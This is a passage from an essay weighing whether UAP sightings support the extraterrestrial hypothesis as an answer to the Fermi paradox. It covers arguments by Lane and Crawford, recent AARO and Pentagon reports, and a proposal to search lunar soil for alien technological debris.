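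He thinks our evidence looks more like occasional, truly unusual sightings than like no trace at all. He finds it hard to see how birds, balloons, helicopters or drones could explain the Nimitz incident, a well-known case involving US Navy pilots. But his main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because he argues that even a one-in-1,000 chance is high enough to consider in decisions with very large stakes.

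### Unidentified anomalous phenomena

Lane's 2025 paper defends the extraterrestrial hypothesis, the idea that an alien civilization is active on Earth today, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He thinks academics treat the idea as taboo for bad reasons, including the belief that no civilization would travel to Earth and then hide. His dual-goals hypothesis is meant to supply a motive for doing so. He also thinks advances in biology have made it less plausible that complex life is rare.

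If Lane is right about the motive, we can't dismiss the hypothesis just because aliens haven't openly contacted us. But a motive for hiding doesn't show that any particular sighting was of aliens. It may even count against the sightings, because pilots should seldom see a probe that is meant to stay hidden and has a million years of engineering behind it. Supporters can reply that some glimpses are accidental, or deliberate, as in Hanson's story about aliens who want to impress us. But then the hypothesis fits both sightings and silence, so neither is much evidence for or against it.

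Crawford gives three reasons for rejecting UAP as a solution to the Fermi paradox. An unexplained sighting has no logical connection to extraterrestrial technology. There is no persuasive evidence that aliens cause any of the sightings. And if aliens were here today, the Galaxy would have to be full of civilizations, for which we have no other evidence. He still wants scientists to study the reports, because they might discover something new.

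His first two reasons are strong. The third works only if visits require many civilizations, but one old civilization with self-replicating probes could visit every planet in the Galaxy. Aliens who shared our origin, as in Hanson's story, could also be nearby even if the rest of the Galaxy were almost empty.

The official findings support Crawford's second reason. *Pentagon report* (Tucker, 2024) describes an official review that found no evidence of alien life in decades of sightings. According to F-NEWS's *Neuer Pentagon-UFO-Bericht*, the Pentagon's office for such sightings, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), published its latest annual report on 20 July 2026. The report covers June 2024 to May 2025, when AARO received 319 reports, 205 of which were still open at the end of the period. AARO attributed all the cases it closed to ordinary causes, such as balloons, birds, drones,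 satellites and, in one case, a person flying a jetpack.

MeriTalk's *AARO Expands Analytic Capabilities to Improve UAP Case Resolution* reports that AARO closed 370 cases, including older ones, and that none provided evidence of breakthrough technology. A new method of modelling sunlight on satellites explained 238 of them. This is a good reason not to assume that an unresolved report describes an unusual sighting, since many of these cases had been unresolved only because nobody had yet done the right calculation.

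The closed cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a report that involved alien technology would probably still be open. AARO is still investigating a report from off the coast of Virginia, in which US Navy personnel described about 100 objects in the air and two probably uncrewed vessels on the water. According to F-NEWS, a few other reports seem to describe performance beyond known technology, and AARO says it often lacks timely sensor data. Without such data, investigators can't confirm or rule out an unusual explanation.

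The Pentagon has also been releasing UAP files since May 2026. It had released five batches by August, and AARO still said that it had no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology from any case (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). A sixth batch, released in September, includes documents about a military programme that studied aerospace threats (CBS News, 2026, *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program*).

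These findings fit a world without visitors, where people sometimes see things they can't identify, but they also fit a world with visitors who hide well. They fit much less well with visitors who often let themselves be seen, since many cameras and military sensors have had the chance to record them clearly.

### Could we detect someone who was hiding?

Crawford thinks the Fermi paradox may come down to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". By "nothing" he means that other civilizations have always been extremely rare. He leans towards rarity because he sees no reason why many independent civilizations would all obey the same rule against contact.

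He suggests searching lunar soil for debris from other civilizations, a test that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake near Earth. Any civilization that works in space produces debris, and starlight can push the smallest pieces out of its planetary system. Over billions of years, specks of unusual alloys, about a thousandth of a millimetre across, could have drifted into our solar system and settled on the Moon. Even civilizations that kept their ships away from us might have been unable to prevent this. Researchers call the specks Arkhipov particles, after the scientist who proposed the idea.

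Finding such particles would show that somebody had worked in space, even if nobody had visited us. If a large enough sample contained none, that would limit how many spacefaring civilizations there could have been, but only as precisely as we know how much dust they make and how well it survives the journey.

Planets with life are also hard to hide. If telescopes find many with rich life but none with technology, one explanation would be that civilizations are hiding, and another would be that complex life hardly ever develops technology. Crawford thinks we may eventually have to send probes to those planets to find out which is true.
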